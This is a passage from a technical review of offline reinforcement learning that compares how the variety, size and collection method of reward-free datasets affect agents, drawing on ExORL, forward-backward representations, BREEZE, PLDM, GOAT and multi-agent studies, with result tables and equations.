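The size of the network matters in a similar way. *BFM-Zero* (2025) trains a policy for a simulated humanoid using human motion recordings, and varies both the network size and the motion dataset. Larger networks followed motions better with almost all the datasets, but with a motion-capture set called LAFAN1, performance stopped improving early as the networks grew, possibly because a larger network needs more data, or more varied data, to be useful. The motion-following results come from a single seed, and the datasets differ in content as well as size. The humanoid also learns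 about dynamics from its own experience in simulation, whereas InFOM's pre-training relies on the reward-free dataset alone.

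## Experiments that vary how the data were collected

If a researcher keeps the number of transitions fixed and changes only the collector, any difference in the results must come from the content of the data, not their amount. In ExORL, a large comparison of this kind from 2022, Yarats and colleagues took a million transitions from each of nine reward-free collectors, trained five offline algorithms on them, and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

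### Exploratory data against data for one task

Offline RL benchmarks had mostly used recordings of an agent learning one task, then tested algorithms on that same task. Yarats and colleagues tested what happens when the task changes. They compared all the data from a Walker learning to stand with data from ProtoRL, which tries to cover the state space. They relabelled both datasets for standing, walking, running and flipping, then trained a separate agent for each task. Averaged over the four tasks, performance was 106 per cent higher with the exploratory data. This average includes standing, which the first Walker had practised, so it probably understates the gain on the three new tasks.

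The 106 per cent figure comes from TD3, an algorithm for agents that can keep practising while they learn. Unlike three of the other four algorithms, it has no protection against overrating actions that are missing from a fixed dataset. CQL lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, TD3+BC penalises departures from the recorded ones, and CRR imitates only the recorded actions it estimates to be better than average. The fifth algorithm, behavioural cloning, imitates every recorded action. TD3 usually did best on exploratory data. Yarats and colleagues suggest that varied data leave fewer unfamiliar actions to overrate and give the agent more freedom to combine parts of different trajectories.

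However, TD3's lead may be partly due to tuning. Yarats and colleagues tuned the offline algorithms on task-specific data from a Cheetah learning to run. Settings that make the algorithms cautious enough for such narrow data may make them too cautious for a varied dataset.

They also gave the collector both a task reward and a bonus for exploring. Data from a Walker that was learning to stand while exploring could also teach it to walk. The same approach failed more clearly when a Cheetah collected data while learning to run forward and then had to run backward. A Walker has to stand before it can walk, but running forward and running backward involve very different states. A dataset therefore needs more variety when the new task is further from the old one.

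### Mixing the two kinds of data

Yarats and colleagues also varied the proportion of exploratory data in a fixed total of 1,000 episodes. TD3 did almost as well on the new tasks with 250 exploratory and 750 task-specific episodes as with 1,000 exploratory ones. This fits the earlier concentrability example, in which a few minutes of stacking were enough to make an infinite coefficient finite. Some exploration is essential when the original data miss the relevant states, but once the data include those states, more exploration may add little.

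The experiment separates the effect of the data's composition from that of its size. It does not show that 250 exploratory episodes alone would be enough, because the other 750 also contain information about how the body moves. It covers only two pairs of tasks, standing and walking for the Walker and the two running directions for the Cheetah.

Mixing in a fairly small share of exploratory data also helped on the original task, bringing TD3 up to the level that TD3+BC reached with purely task-specific data. TD3+BC and behavioural cloning could not make good use of the mixture because both stay close to the recorded behaviour, which works poorly when the data combine several kinds of movement and few of them serve the task.

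### When random actions collect better data

On the Jaco arm's reaching task, random actions produced better data than any of the eight exploration algorithms. The algorithms drove the arm to positions outside its useful workspace, where it earned little reward. Random actions kept the hand close to its starting position and so closer to the target. A collection method can cover more of the state space while recording fewer of the states relevant to a task.

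On Walker, by contrast, random data were much worse than data from ICM, ProtoRL or APS, which all gave similar results. On Cheetah's running task, even the exploration algorithms seem to have found too few fast-moving states, and the trained agents performed well below an optimal policy. Comparing equal-sized datasets from different collection methods therefore measures the combined effect of variety and the share of the data that covers states useful for the task.

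### Larger collection budgets

Yarats and colleagues also ran all nine collectors on Walker for between 100,000 and 10 million transitions. Offline agents trained on the larger datasets generally walked and ran better. Gains on the running task were beginning to flatten by 10 million transitions, although the agents had not reached optimal performance. The best small datasets came from DIAYN, which learns skills, and the best large ones came from ICM, which seeks out prediction errors. Even random data improved with size, which suggests that walking does not require very sophisticated exploration.

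Changing the number of transitions in this experiment also changes the behaviour in the dataset and how often each transition is reused. An exploration algorithm has had little time to learn how to explore after only 100 episodes, so a larger dataset also includes behaviour from after it has learned more. If training stayed at the standard 500,000 updates of 1,024 transitions, each transition in the smallest dataset was used about 5,120 times on average, compared with 51 times in the largest.

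### Changing only the exploration objective

ExORL's collectors are different algorithms, so their data can differ for many reasons. In 2025, Suttle and colleagues made a narrower comparison by using one collector, APT, and changing only the kind of entropy it tried to maximise. They tested Shannon entropy, behavioural entropy with eight settings, and Rényi entropy, another adjustable measure of spread, and also collected data with RND and SMM. They trained TD3, CQL and CRR on each standard dataset of 500,000 transitions for 100,000 updates, with five seeds. The table gives the best score that any run achieved.

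| Task | Behavioural | Rényi | Shannon | RND | SMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 990 | 989 | 955 | 948 | 496 |
| Walker, walk | 905 | 878 | 896 | 736 | 409 |
| Walker, run | 385 | 441 | 361 | 341 | 140 |
| Quadruped, walk | 845 | 777 | 756 | 699 | 425 |
| Quadruped, run | 522 | 491 | 490 | 491 | 275 |

Behavioural entropy had the best score on four of the five tasks, but it had 120 runs per task (eight datasets × three algorithms × five seeds), while RND had 15. If all the runs came from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 points, the best of 120 would still beat the best of 15 by about 40 points on average. Luck could therefore explain some of the smaller leads, but it is unlikely to explain SMM's poor results.

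Suttle and colleagues also collected one larger dataset, with 3 million transitions from the Shannon collector. Compared with the dataset of 500,000, it improved results on Walker's standing and running tasks but worsened them on both Quadruped tasks. TD3 also did worse with it on Walker's walking task. The number of training updates may have been too low for the larger dataset. With ExORL's default batch size, 100,000 updates would use each transition about 205 times in the smaller dataset and 34 times in the larger one. Collecting six times as much data with the same exploration objective may therefore not help if the amount of training stays the same.

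### Why zero-shot agents fail on poor data

All of these agents had access to their task's reward during training. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* tests agents that pre-train without it. The researchers sampled 100,000 transitions uniformly from each of ExORL's finished RND, DIAYN and random datasets, so even these small samples include behaviour from every stage of the collector's training. They evaluated agents on 17 tasks with Walker, Quadruped, Jaco and a point-mass maze.

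Forward-backward (FB) representations did badly on such small samples because they overestimated values. To learn the value of a recorded action, FB takes the next state from the data but the next action from its own policy, which picks the action with the highest current value estimate. If the dataset lacks that action, the data cannot correct an overestimate, and further training spreads the error to preceding states. In the maze, FB's predicted values rose as the dataset shrank and were higher with random data than with RND data, although the resulting policies earned little reward.

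To test the effect of missing actions, researchers removed every leftward action from the RND maze data. The remaining data were still sufficient for reaching two chosen goals, but FB overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither. A conservative version of FB reached both. This test separates action variety from state coverage better than a comparison of collectors can, although it used only one small maze.

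### Conservative training

The conservative version, VC-FB, adds a penalty to FB's usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VC-FB}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{FB}} + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top z\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top z\big] - \mathcal{H}(\mu)\Big).$$

Here $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ is the estimated value of an action for the task with vector $z$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mu$ is a distribution that favours actions with high estimates, and $\mathcal{H}(\mu)$ is its entropy. The penalty lowers the estimates for the actions that $\mu$ favours and raises those for recorded actions. If the maze agent values a recorded move to the right at 40 and an unrecorded move to the left at 70, training pushes the two estimates towards each other. CQL does the same for one task, whereas VC-FB averages the penalty over many task vectors.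 The weight $\alpha$ grows when the overestimation exceeds a set limit. A related method, MC-FB, lowers the predicted number of visits to future states instead of the values.

Scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. FB scored 256 on the full datasets but only 99 across all the samples of 100,000 transitions, where MC-FB scored 136 and VC-FB 148. VC-FB recovered 49 of the 157 points that FB lost when the data shrank, or about 31 per cent. It also scored about 20 per cent higher than CQL, which was trained separately on each task with reward-labelled data.

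Conservative training made less difference as the researchers increased the RND data from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, with the gap between FB and the conservative methods narrowing. On the full RND dataset, FB scored 389 and VC-FB 390. Because each sample came from the same finished dataset, this comparison varies size without making the collector more experienced. A larger sample still tends to cover more states and actions, but the mixture of recorded behaviour stays the same.

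On the full datasets, the choice of collector made a much larger difference than conservative training did. FB scored 269 with DIAYN data and 111 with random data. On Walker, variety mattered more than size. VC-FB averaged 394 over the four tasks with 100,000 RND transitions, but 133 with the full random dataset, which is about 100 times as large. On Quadruped, the two datasets gave almost equal averages, 156 and 159.

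### No collector is best everywhere

The next table shows scores averaged over the tasks in each environment, for the samples of 100,000 transitions. Offline TD3 trains on each task with its rewards, while VC-FB pre-trains without rewards.

| Environment | TD3, RND data | TD3, DIAYN data | TD3, random data | VC-FB, RND data | VC-FB, DIAYN data | VC-FB, random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 205 | 155 | 139 | 394 | 257 | 112 |
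| Quadruped | 73 | 487 | 174 | 156 | 299 | 104 |
| Maze | 366 | 635 | 0 | 285 | 228 | 7 |
| Jaco | 0 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The researchers informally describe the diversity of RND data as high, DIAYN data as medium and random data as low. They acknowledge that no clear metric for dataset quality exists, and rank the datasets by how well offline TD3 had previously performed with them in the maze. With only 100,000 transitions, however, TD3 did better in the same maze with DIAYN data than with RND data, and on Quadruped it did better with random data than with RND data. The collector rated most diverse was therefore not reliably the best, and the ranking depended on the algorithm as well as the environment. TD3's best Jaco result came from random data, as in the original ExORL experiment, but all the Jaco scores in the table are very low.

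These datasets differ in more than state coverage. In ExORL's settings, DIAYN keeps the same skill for 50 steps at a time, while the random collector chooses a new action at every step, so DIAYN's data contain longer coordinated movements. A better result with DIAYN data could come from the states it visited, the actions it took there, or how long it kept up a movement. To separate these explanations, a researcher could reset a simulator to the same set of states and record either one action or several from each, keeping the total number of transitions equal.

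In the maze, the point mass always starts in the top-left room. With 100,000 RND or DIAYN transitions, none of the tested methods scored above 0 for reaching the bottom-right room, even those trained with that task's rewards. FB, VC-FB and MC-FB still scored 0 with the full RND dataset. Conservative training can prevent an agent from relying on bad estimates, but it cannot provide a route that the agent has failed to learn from the data.

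### BREEZE

*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind InFOM) reports that VC-FB and MC-FB only partly correct FB's estimates. FB's predictions of future visits should never be negative, but many of the learned values were negative and others were far too large, even with RND data.

Their method, BREEZE, learns a task's value from the actions in the dataset, so it does not have to evaluate unfamiliar ones when it forms this estimate. It uses an expectile loss, like the one in InFOM's fine-tuning, to favour the better recorded actions. Its policy is a *diffusion model*, which generates an action by gradually removing noise. During training, each recorded action receives a weight proportional to

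$$\exp\big(\alpha\,[F(s,a,z)^\top z - V(s,z)]\big),$$

where $V(s,z)$ is the estimated value of the state. An action that looks better than the state's usual standard gets a larger weight. When the agent has to act, the model proposes several actions and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. BREEZE also replaces FB's simple networks with attention-based ones, which can represent more complex relations between states, actions and tasks.

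The researchers tested BREEZE on full ExORL datasets from four collectors and on samples of 100,000 transitions from each. The table compares BREEZE with FB on Walker and Quadruped.

| Environment and collector | FB, 100,000 | FB, full | BREEZE, 100,000 | BREEZE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, RND | 264 | 661 | 525 | 693 |
| Walker, APS | 370 | 517 | 539 | 637 |
| Walker, ProtoRL | 415 | 650 | 553 | 663 |
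| Walker, DIAYN | 202 | 338 | 330 | 463 |
| Quadruped, RND | 176 | 671 | 474 | 725 |
| Quadruped, APS | 340 | 668 | 556 | 698 |
| Quadruped, ProtoRL | 198 | 222 | 181 | 389 |
| Quadruped, DIAYN | 295 | 562 | 446 | 666 |

Including the results on Jaco, FB's scores average 193 with the small samples and 366 with the full datasets. BREEZE averages 311 with the small samples, so it recovers about two-thirds of what FB loses. BREEZE also beats FB on the full datasets, where it averages 442, so not all of its advantage comes from handling scarce data better. VC-FB and MC-FB average 211 and 198 on the small samples, only 9 and 2 per cent above FB, which is a much smaller improvement than in the original study. The new experiments use different collectors and leave out the maze, which may explain some of the difference.

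BREEZE's one clear failure was on Quadruped with 100,000 ProtoRL transitions, where it scored 181, compared with 198 for FB and 240 for MC-FB. The scores varied a lot between runs. It is also unclear which part of BREEZE helps it learn from small datasets, because the experiments that removed its parts one at a time used the full datasets.

With FB, the best collector depended on the size of the dataset. RND produced the best full datasets for both bodies. With only 100,000 transitions, ProtoRL and APS did better than RND on Walker, and all three other collectors did better than RND on Quadruped. Yarats and colleagues had found a similar change on Walker, with DIAYN best at small budgets and ICM best at large ones. In their experiment, the algorithms may have needed time to learn to explore. Here, the smaller samples were drawn from finished datasets, so inexperience cannot explain the change.

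A plausible explanation is that a very varied dataset has too few transitions in each part of the state space. If 100,000 transitions are spread evenly over 50,000 small regions, each region has only two, whereas spreading them over 5,000 regions gives each one 20, and the agent can learn much more about what its actions do there. More variety would then help only once the dataset is large enough to include sufficient transitions in each region. No one has tested this directly by measuring the density of the ExORL samples, and the large variation between runs leaves some of the rankings uncertain.

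### Large but narrow datasets

A sample of 100,000 exploratory transitions is small, but it may still be varied. D4RL, another offline benchmark, provides larger datasets that mostly record attempts at one task. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* uses six of these datasets, for a two-legged walker and a cheetah. FB reached 10 per cent of CQL's score. VC-FB scored 6.8 times as high as FB but still lower than CQL, which had the advantage of being trained for the task. A large dataset of one behaviour can therefore harm FB's performance even more than a small dataset of many behaviours.

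In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) introduce RLDP, a method that tries to avoid this problem when learning state features. FB learns its features together with its policies, so overrated actions can distort the features. RLDP learns the features first, by predicting what follows the recorded actions up to five steps ahead. At this stage, it never has to predict what an unrecorded action would do.

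Prediction alone has a weakness, because a network can make states easier to predict by giving them all similar features. Such features cannot distinguish many different rewards. RLDP therefore adds a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top] - I\big\|^2,$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the vector of features and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the features are uncorrelated and equally large on average. With two features that are always equal to each other and sometimes 1 and sometimes −1, every entry of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ is 1. The off-diagonal entries should be 0, so the penalty is 2. If the two features vary independently, it is 0.

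RLDP beat all the alternatives on five of six D4RL datasets, each with 1 or 2 million transitions. Jajoo and colleagues trained every method's policy with the same extra penalty for departing from recorded actions, so the comparison is mainly between the methods' features. RLDP had no consistent advantage on ExORL's varied RND data. Averaged over four tasks each, it scored 613 to FB's 554 on Quadruped, but 624 to FB's 764 on Walker. Learning features from recorded actions thus seems most useful when the data contain few alternative actions.

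The D4RL results are weaker evidence about unseen goals because the agents had to perform the same task that the datasets' creators had trained their original agents to do. The pre-training methods did not see the task's reward, but the recordings already contained attempts at the task, and in some cases expert performances. Success therefore shows that a method can learn from a narrow range of behaviour, but it does not show that such data can prepare an agent for a very different goal.

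### A dataset that covers the space and a policy that does

An exploration algorithm produces a dataset and a final policy, and the dataset can be good even if the policy is not. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* demonstrates this in a small world with a central room and corridors to rooms on either side. Several exploration algorithms visited different rooms over the course of training, so their datasets were varied, but at any one time their policies often stayed mostly in a single region.

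RND's reward for visiting a room falls once its predictor has learned that room, so the policy moves elsewhere. If the predictor later becomes less accurate in the first room, the policy may return. The dataset records every visit, including those to rooms the final policy no longer favors. This account fits an ExORL experiment in which Yarats and colleagues trained agents on only the later parts of ICM's recordings and found that the early transitions were important to keep.

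The 2026 study also measured how much of a U-shaped maze each final policy covered in 50 trajectories. With positions and velocities as input, RND's policy covered 48 per cent of the cells and a random policy covered 76 per cent. However, RND's datasets led to much better zero-shot policies than datasets of random actions did on Walker and in ExORL's maze, so the coverage result does not show that random actions collect better data.

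ROVER, the method that the study introduces, trains the final policy itself to cover the space. With a finite number of states, it minimises

$$\sum_s d^\pi(s)^2,$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$. A policy that spends all its time in one of four rooms scores 1, and one that divides its time equally scores 0.25. For parts of the environment that its recordings do not cover, ROVER's dynamics model predicts a move to an artificial *sink state*. The cost of this state determines how readily the policy ventures into the unknown. Without it, when the model could learn only from the most recent recordings, the policy kept losing rooms it had already found and then rediscovering them.

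ROVER's policy covered 83 per cent of the U-shaped maze, and CIC, a method that learns diverse skills, covered 82 per cent. When the agent saw images instead of coordinates, ROVER still covered 81 per cent, but CIC fell to 20 per cent. So far, the evidence comes from simple mazes with four possible actions.

A covering policy is most useful when a new task's reward can't be computed from old recordings. For example, a robot might have to find which of several identical doors is unlocked today. Last week's recordings can't be relabelled for that goal, so the robot has to visit the doors again, and a policy that reaches all of them gives it a better start. But if the goal is to put one cube on another, the reward depends only on positions already in the recordings. An offline agent can then learn from the whole dataset, even if the collector's final policy would never leave one corner of the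 table.

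## Tests on held-out goals, tasks and mazes

An ExORL dataset contains only what its collector reached, so when an agent fails a task, it is hard to tell which missing experience caused the failure. The cause is clearer when researchers deliberately leave out one kind of experience and test the agent on it. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, using 23 datasets from two simulated navigation environments. They trained six methods on recordings without rewards and compared how well each performed when different kinds of experience were missing.

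### Two rooms and a door

In the simpler environment, a dot moves around a 64 × 64 pixel picture of two rooms with one door between them. Each test starts the dot at a random place and sets a goal in the other room. The test is a success if the dot comes within 1.4 pixels of the goal in 200 steps. The standard dataset has 3 million transitions, in about 30,000 recordings of 91 steps, and the dot passes through the door in about 35 per cent of the recordings. For another dataset of the same size, Sobal and colleagues kept the dot in a single room throughout each recording.

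Four of the methods train goal-conditioned policies with hindsight. GCBC imitates the actions that preceded each goal, while GCIQL also learns how valuable each action is for reaching the goal. HIQL adds a policy that proposes subgoals, and CRL learns which goals tend to follow which states. HILP instead trains a policy to follow a direction through a learned space of states.

The last method, *planning with a latent dynamics model* (PLDM), has no policy. An encoder $h$ turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a predictor $f$ estimates how an action changes them:

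$$\hat z_0 = h(s_0), \qquad \hat z_t = f(\hat z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

Training makes each prediction match the encoding of the picture that came next in the recording. Extra penalties stop the encoder from giving every picture the same encoding. At test time, a planner simulates many action sequences and looks for the one that minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big\| h(g) - \hat z_t \big\|,$$

where $g$ is the goal picture and $H$ is how many steps ahead it plans. The dot takes the first action, and the planner starts again.

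The table shows success rates averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Standard data | No recordings through the door |
|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 86% | 8% |
| CRL | 89% | 15% |
| GCIQL | 94% | 22% |
| HIQL | 96% | 26% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| PLDM | 80% | 34% |

Both datasets have 3 million transitions, so the drop cannot be due to having less data. The differences among the four goal-conditioned methods are less certain, because HIQL's result on the restricted data varied a lot between seeds.

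### Why a goal can be unfamiliar when its state is not

The goal-conditioned methods failed even though the data covered both rooms. Their policies take a current state and a goal as inputs, so their performance depends on which pairs of states and goals they trained on. Hindsight relabeling takes the goal from later in the same recording as the state. If every recording stays in one room, the policy never trains on a state in one room paired with a goal in the other.

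Suppose we divide each of the two rooms into 100 squares. There are 40,000 ordered pairs of a start square and a goal square, and half of them have squares in different rooms. The restricted data can cover all 200 squares without including any of these 20,000 cross-room pairs, which are the only pairs tested. A concentrability coefficient would then be finite for states but infinite for start-goal pairs.

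Sobal and colleagues found that pairing states with goals chosen at random from other recordings did not improve generalisation. Random pairing supplies the missing pairs, but no recording shows which action leads from each state to its new goal.

HILP and PLDM depend less on these pairs. HILP's policy takes a direction as input, and even a short recording shows movement in some direction. PLDM's model only has to predict what happens next, and the planner joins the predictions into a route.

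However, the door experiment does not isolate the effect of missing pairs, because removing every trip through the door also removes every example of the dot crossing between the rooms. PLDM's model must therefore predict movement through the gap without having been trained on it, which may be why its success rate fell. HILP must also generalise, since no recording connects the two rooms. HILP's network may place pictures of the dot on either side of the door close together because they look almost the same.

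### Shorter, noisier and smaller datasets

Shortening the recordings tests missing pairs more cleanly because the data can still include trips through the door. Sobal and colleagues used recordings of 91, 64, 32 and 16 steps and kept the total close to 3 million transitions. The longest routes take about 90 steps, so an agent would need to join at least six of the shortest recordings. The goal-conditioned methods failed when recordings were short, but HILP still did well, and PLDM could also plan routes longer than any recording.

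A dataset of 3 million transitions contains about 138 million pairs of an earlier and a later state if its recordings are 91 steps long, but only about 25.5 million if they are 16 steps long. With 16-step recordings, no pair is more than 16 steps apart, so a goal on the far side of the other room is outside the training distribution even though the dataset contains both rooms and the door.

Random movement has a similar effect. In the standard data, the dot roughly keeps to one direction during a recording, and the two points furthest apart on its path are about 28 pixels from each other on average. When it picks a random direction at every step, that distance falls to about 10 pixels. As the researchers replaced standard recordings with random ones, HILP and PLDM held up best. Together, the random recordings can still cover both rooms because each starts at a random location, unlike those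 in ExORL's maze.

PLDM performed best on small datasets, reaching a success rate of almost 50 per cent with only a few thousand transitions. HILP, which was best at handling missing pairs, needed more data than the other methods, although it reached 100 per cent once it had enough. Whether to collect more recordings or longer ones therefore depends on the method. PLDM is slow to use, taking about 13 seconds per episode compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL.

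### A new task and new mazes

Sobal and colleagues also tested a task in which the dot has to avoid a pursuer rather than reach a goal. A goal-conditioned policy cannot represent this task, but PLDM can plan to maximise its distance from the pursuer instead of minimising it, and HILP can reverse its direction. Without further training, PLDM avoided the pursuer more successfully than HILP.

In the other environment, the walls differ from maze to maze. Each maze is a 4 × 4 grid with 8 to 12 open cells, all connected, and the agent sees it from above. Each of the four datasets contains 1 million transitions of random movement.

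| Training mazes | Recordings per maze | Transitions per maze |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 40 | 250 | 25,000 |

This design varies the number of mazes while keeping the total amount of data fixed, so adding mazes leaves less data for each one. The researchers tested every agent on 40 new mazes, with the start and goal at least three cells apart. PLDM generalised to new mazes even after training on only five, and none of the other methods succeeded reliably. All six methods succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when trained and tested in a single maze, so the difficulty came from changing the maze.

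Agents trained on five mazes were also tested in new mazes that differed from the nearest training maze by an increasing number of cells. Every method except PLDM got worse as the difference grew. PLDM can learn that walls block movement and then plan a new route, whereas a policy has to infer the right action directly from an unfamiliar picture. PLDM may also have benefited from using a small convolutional network in this experiment, because the network preserved the picture's spatial layout, which suits a local rule such as "walls block movement".

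Both environments involve simple navigation, and Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to physical robots. Still, the maze experiment shows that a method can need very few training environments if what it learns also holds in new ones.

### Goals outside the recorded region

In the two-room tests, the goal states themselves were familiar. Yang, Lin and colleagues had earlier studied goals in regions missing from the data (*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, 2023). Their methods need no human reward labels, because they can compute a reward by checking whether a state is close enough to the goal.

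The simplest example is a point moving on a plane. The training recordings mostly lead to goals on the upper half of a circle with a radius of 10. The test goals lie all around that circle and another with a radius of 20. Heading straight for the goal always works, so a network could learn this rule from the upper half and apply it everywhere. The table shows success rates on the larger circle, averaged over five seeds.

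| Method | 10 expert recordings | 10 noisy recordings | 50 noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 45% | 6% | 10% |
| Imitation with hindsight (GCSL) | 3% | 12% | 33% |
| Weighted imitation (WGCSL) | 40% | 53% | 81% |
| Pessimistic values (CQL with hindsight) | 1% | 16% | 75% |
| GOAT | 48% | 69% | 92% |

The two sets of 10 recordings differ in quality and variety. Noise helped GOAT and CQL but ruined ordinary imitation, which copied the noise. Increasing the number of noisy recordings from 10 to 50 helped every method, CQL the most. The larger set also covers more of the plane, so the improvement could come from size, coverage or both.

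With the 10 expert recordings, CQL's trajectories stayed in the upper half. Yang and colleagues tried five strengths of its penalty on unfamiliar actions, and none raised its success on the larger circle above 9 per cent with those recordings. Weighted imitation instead trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(s,a,g)\,\log \pi(a \mid s,g)\,\big],$$

where the weight $w$ includes a factor $\exp(\beta A)$. The *advantage* $A$ estimates how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice for that goal. With $\beta = 2$, an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with an advantage of −0.5. The policy learns to copy the better recorded actions, and nothing in this objective penalises what its network does for goals elsewhere.

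GOAT changes WGCSL in two main ways. It averages five value networks to estimate the advantage better, and it gives more weight to state-goal pairs on which the networks' estimates differ, since these pairs tend to be rare in the data.

### The GOAT benchmark

Yang and colleagues then built a benchmark with a simulated robot arm and hand. Each of its nine datasets covers only part of the goal space. Nine tasks use goals from the part the data covers, and 17 are out of distribution. For example, one dataset only shows an arm pushing a box on the right side of a table, and the tests move the starting position, the goal, or both to the left side.

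| Method | In-distribution tasks | Out-of-distribution tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT with expectile regression | 91% | 71% |
| WGCSL | 88% | 62% |
| CQL with hindsight | 69% | 47% |
| GoFAR | 83% | 41% |
| Imitation | 60% | 22% |

In the pushing tests, this version of GOAT succeeded in 96 per cent of trials when everything was on the right, and in about 76 per cent when the box started on the left and had to stay there. It succeeded in 25 per cent of trials when an object had to slide further than in the recordings, so good extrapolation on one task does not guarantee it on another.

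GoFAR also uses weighted imitation but did worse than CQL on out-of-distribution goals, so weighting alone cannot be enough. GoFAR trains its policy on the original goals without hindsight relabeling, so it learns from a narrower range of state-goal pairs. Yang and colleagues tuned GOAT's settings for each group of tasks, which may have inflated its lead over WGCSL.

The benefit extended to online fine-tuning. The researchers pre-trained agents on the right side of the table and then let them practise on both sides. Most pre-trained agents learned faster than an agent with no pre-training, and GOAT was the most efficient. GCSL learned at about the same rate as the agent with no pre-training.

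### What GOAT's bound guarantees

The theory behind GOAT bounds how far a policy falls short of the best one on test goals. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigg[\text{imitation error} + \text{expert gap} + d_1(\mathcal{T},\mathcal{S}) + \sqrt{\frac{\log 2|\Pi| + \log(1/\delta)}{2m}}\,\Bigg].$$

The imitation error measures how far the policy is from the weighted recorded behaviour, and the expert gap measures how far that behaviour is from the best policy. The training and test distributions of start-goal pairs are $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{T}$, and $d_1$ is a distance between them, ranging from 0 to 2. The number of training samples is $m$, and the number of possible policies is $|\Pi|$.

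Quadrupling the number of samples halves the square root if nothing else changes, but more samples from the same distribution do not change $d_1$. Yang and colleagues prove that a uniform training distribution minimises the largest possible shift. They use this to justify giving more weight to rare pairs, although weighting cannot add pairs that the data lack. In the experiments, this weighting raised out-of-distribution success by 4.5 percentage points.

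For goals completely outside the recorded region, $d_1$ is 2. With $\gamma = 0.98$, as in the paper's experiments, and rewards of at most 1, the bound is then at least 10,000, but no policy's return can exceed 50. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about pushing a box on the left side of the table, where GOAT's success depends on how its network extrapolates.

### More goals or more recordings per goal

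An experimenter can separate variety from quantity by independently varying the number of training goals and the amount of data for each goal. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, using data that include rewards. They trained transformers on *learning histories*, which are recordings of other agents as they learn a task. The trained model takes its own past episodes, including their rewards, as input and adapts to a new task without changing its weights.

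In one environment, the agent has to find an invisible target in a grid. For a 19 × 19 grid, the researchers used 75, 150 or 300 training targets, with one or five histories for each. Another environment has a hidden key and door, and its datasets cover 250, 500 or 1,000 combinations. All the methods did better on unseen targets with more training targets or more histories per target.

The effect of extra histories per target depended on the algorithm. With enough targets in the key-and-door task, the methods that learned values did almost as well with one history per target as with five. *Algorithm Distillation*, which only imitates the recorded actions, did noticeably worse with one. Adding histories per target increases only the quantity of data, but adding targets also adds histories, so the gain from more targets combines variety with quantity. Comparing the dataset of 300 targets with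 one history each to the dataset of 75 targets with five each (375 histories) would come close to isolating variety, but the researchers analyzed each factor separately.

Results on XLand-MiniGrid, a more varied set of games, show how much the training objective can matter. When trained on 1 per cent of an existing dataset, Algorithm Distillation earned an average return of 0.21 in its last test episode, while the value-learning methods earned between 0.39 and 0.45. In earlier work, Algorithm Distillation needed 100 times as much data and about three times as many practice episodes to reach about 0.4.

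In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) compare the effects of adding tasks and adding transitions when training teams of agents. Their data also include rewards. One environment is a warehouse where robots fetch shelves, and the tasks differ in the layout and the number of robots. The models were trained on up to eight of these tasks, then tested on new ones without further training.

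Adding transitions while keeping the set of warehouse tasks fixed improved performance on the training tasks, but performance on new tasks levelled off. Adding training tasks raised performance on new tasks almost every time, even while performance on the training tasks fell. At best, models trained on several tasks did about 5.4 times as well on the new warehouse tasks as models trained on one. In the other three environments, the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.2.

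Every task came with the same number of recordings, so eight tasks also provided about eight times as many recordings as one. But if quantity alone explained the improvement, adding transitions to a fixed set of tasks should have helped almost as much, and it didn't. Together, the two warehouse experiments are therefore fairly strong evidence that variety helps. A stronger test would keep the total number of transitions fixed, as Sobal and colleagues did in their maze experiment, and divide them among different numbers of tasks.

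According to Hidaoui and colleagues, *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) also found, in work on single agents, that increasing a dataset's variety improved generalisation much more than increasing its size. In that work, simple imitation typically beat several offline RL methods on held-out tasks, but in the multi-agent experiments, the methods that learned values generally did better than imitation.

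Hidaoui and colleagues explain their results with a bound on the shortfall on a new task $z_{\text{test}}$:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2L\,\min_i d(z_i, z_{\text{test}}).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the largest shortfall on any training task, $d$ measures how much the rewards and dynamics of two tasks differ, and $L$ limits how quickly a policy's return can change with that difference. If $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is 0.1, $L$ is 1 and the nearest training task is 0.3 away from the unseen task, the bound is 0.7. Perfect performance on the training tasks would reduce it only to 0.6, whereas adding a training task at a distance of 0.1 would reduce it to 0.3. Adding another copy of an existing training task would not help. The bound is less useful when a small change to a task, such as one extra wall, completely changes what a policy can achieve.

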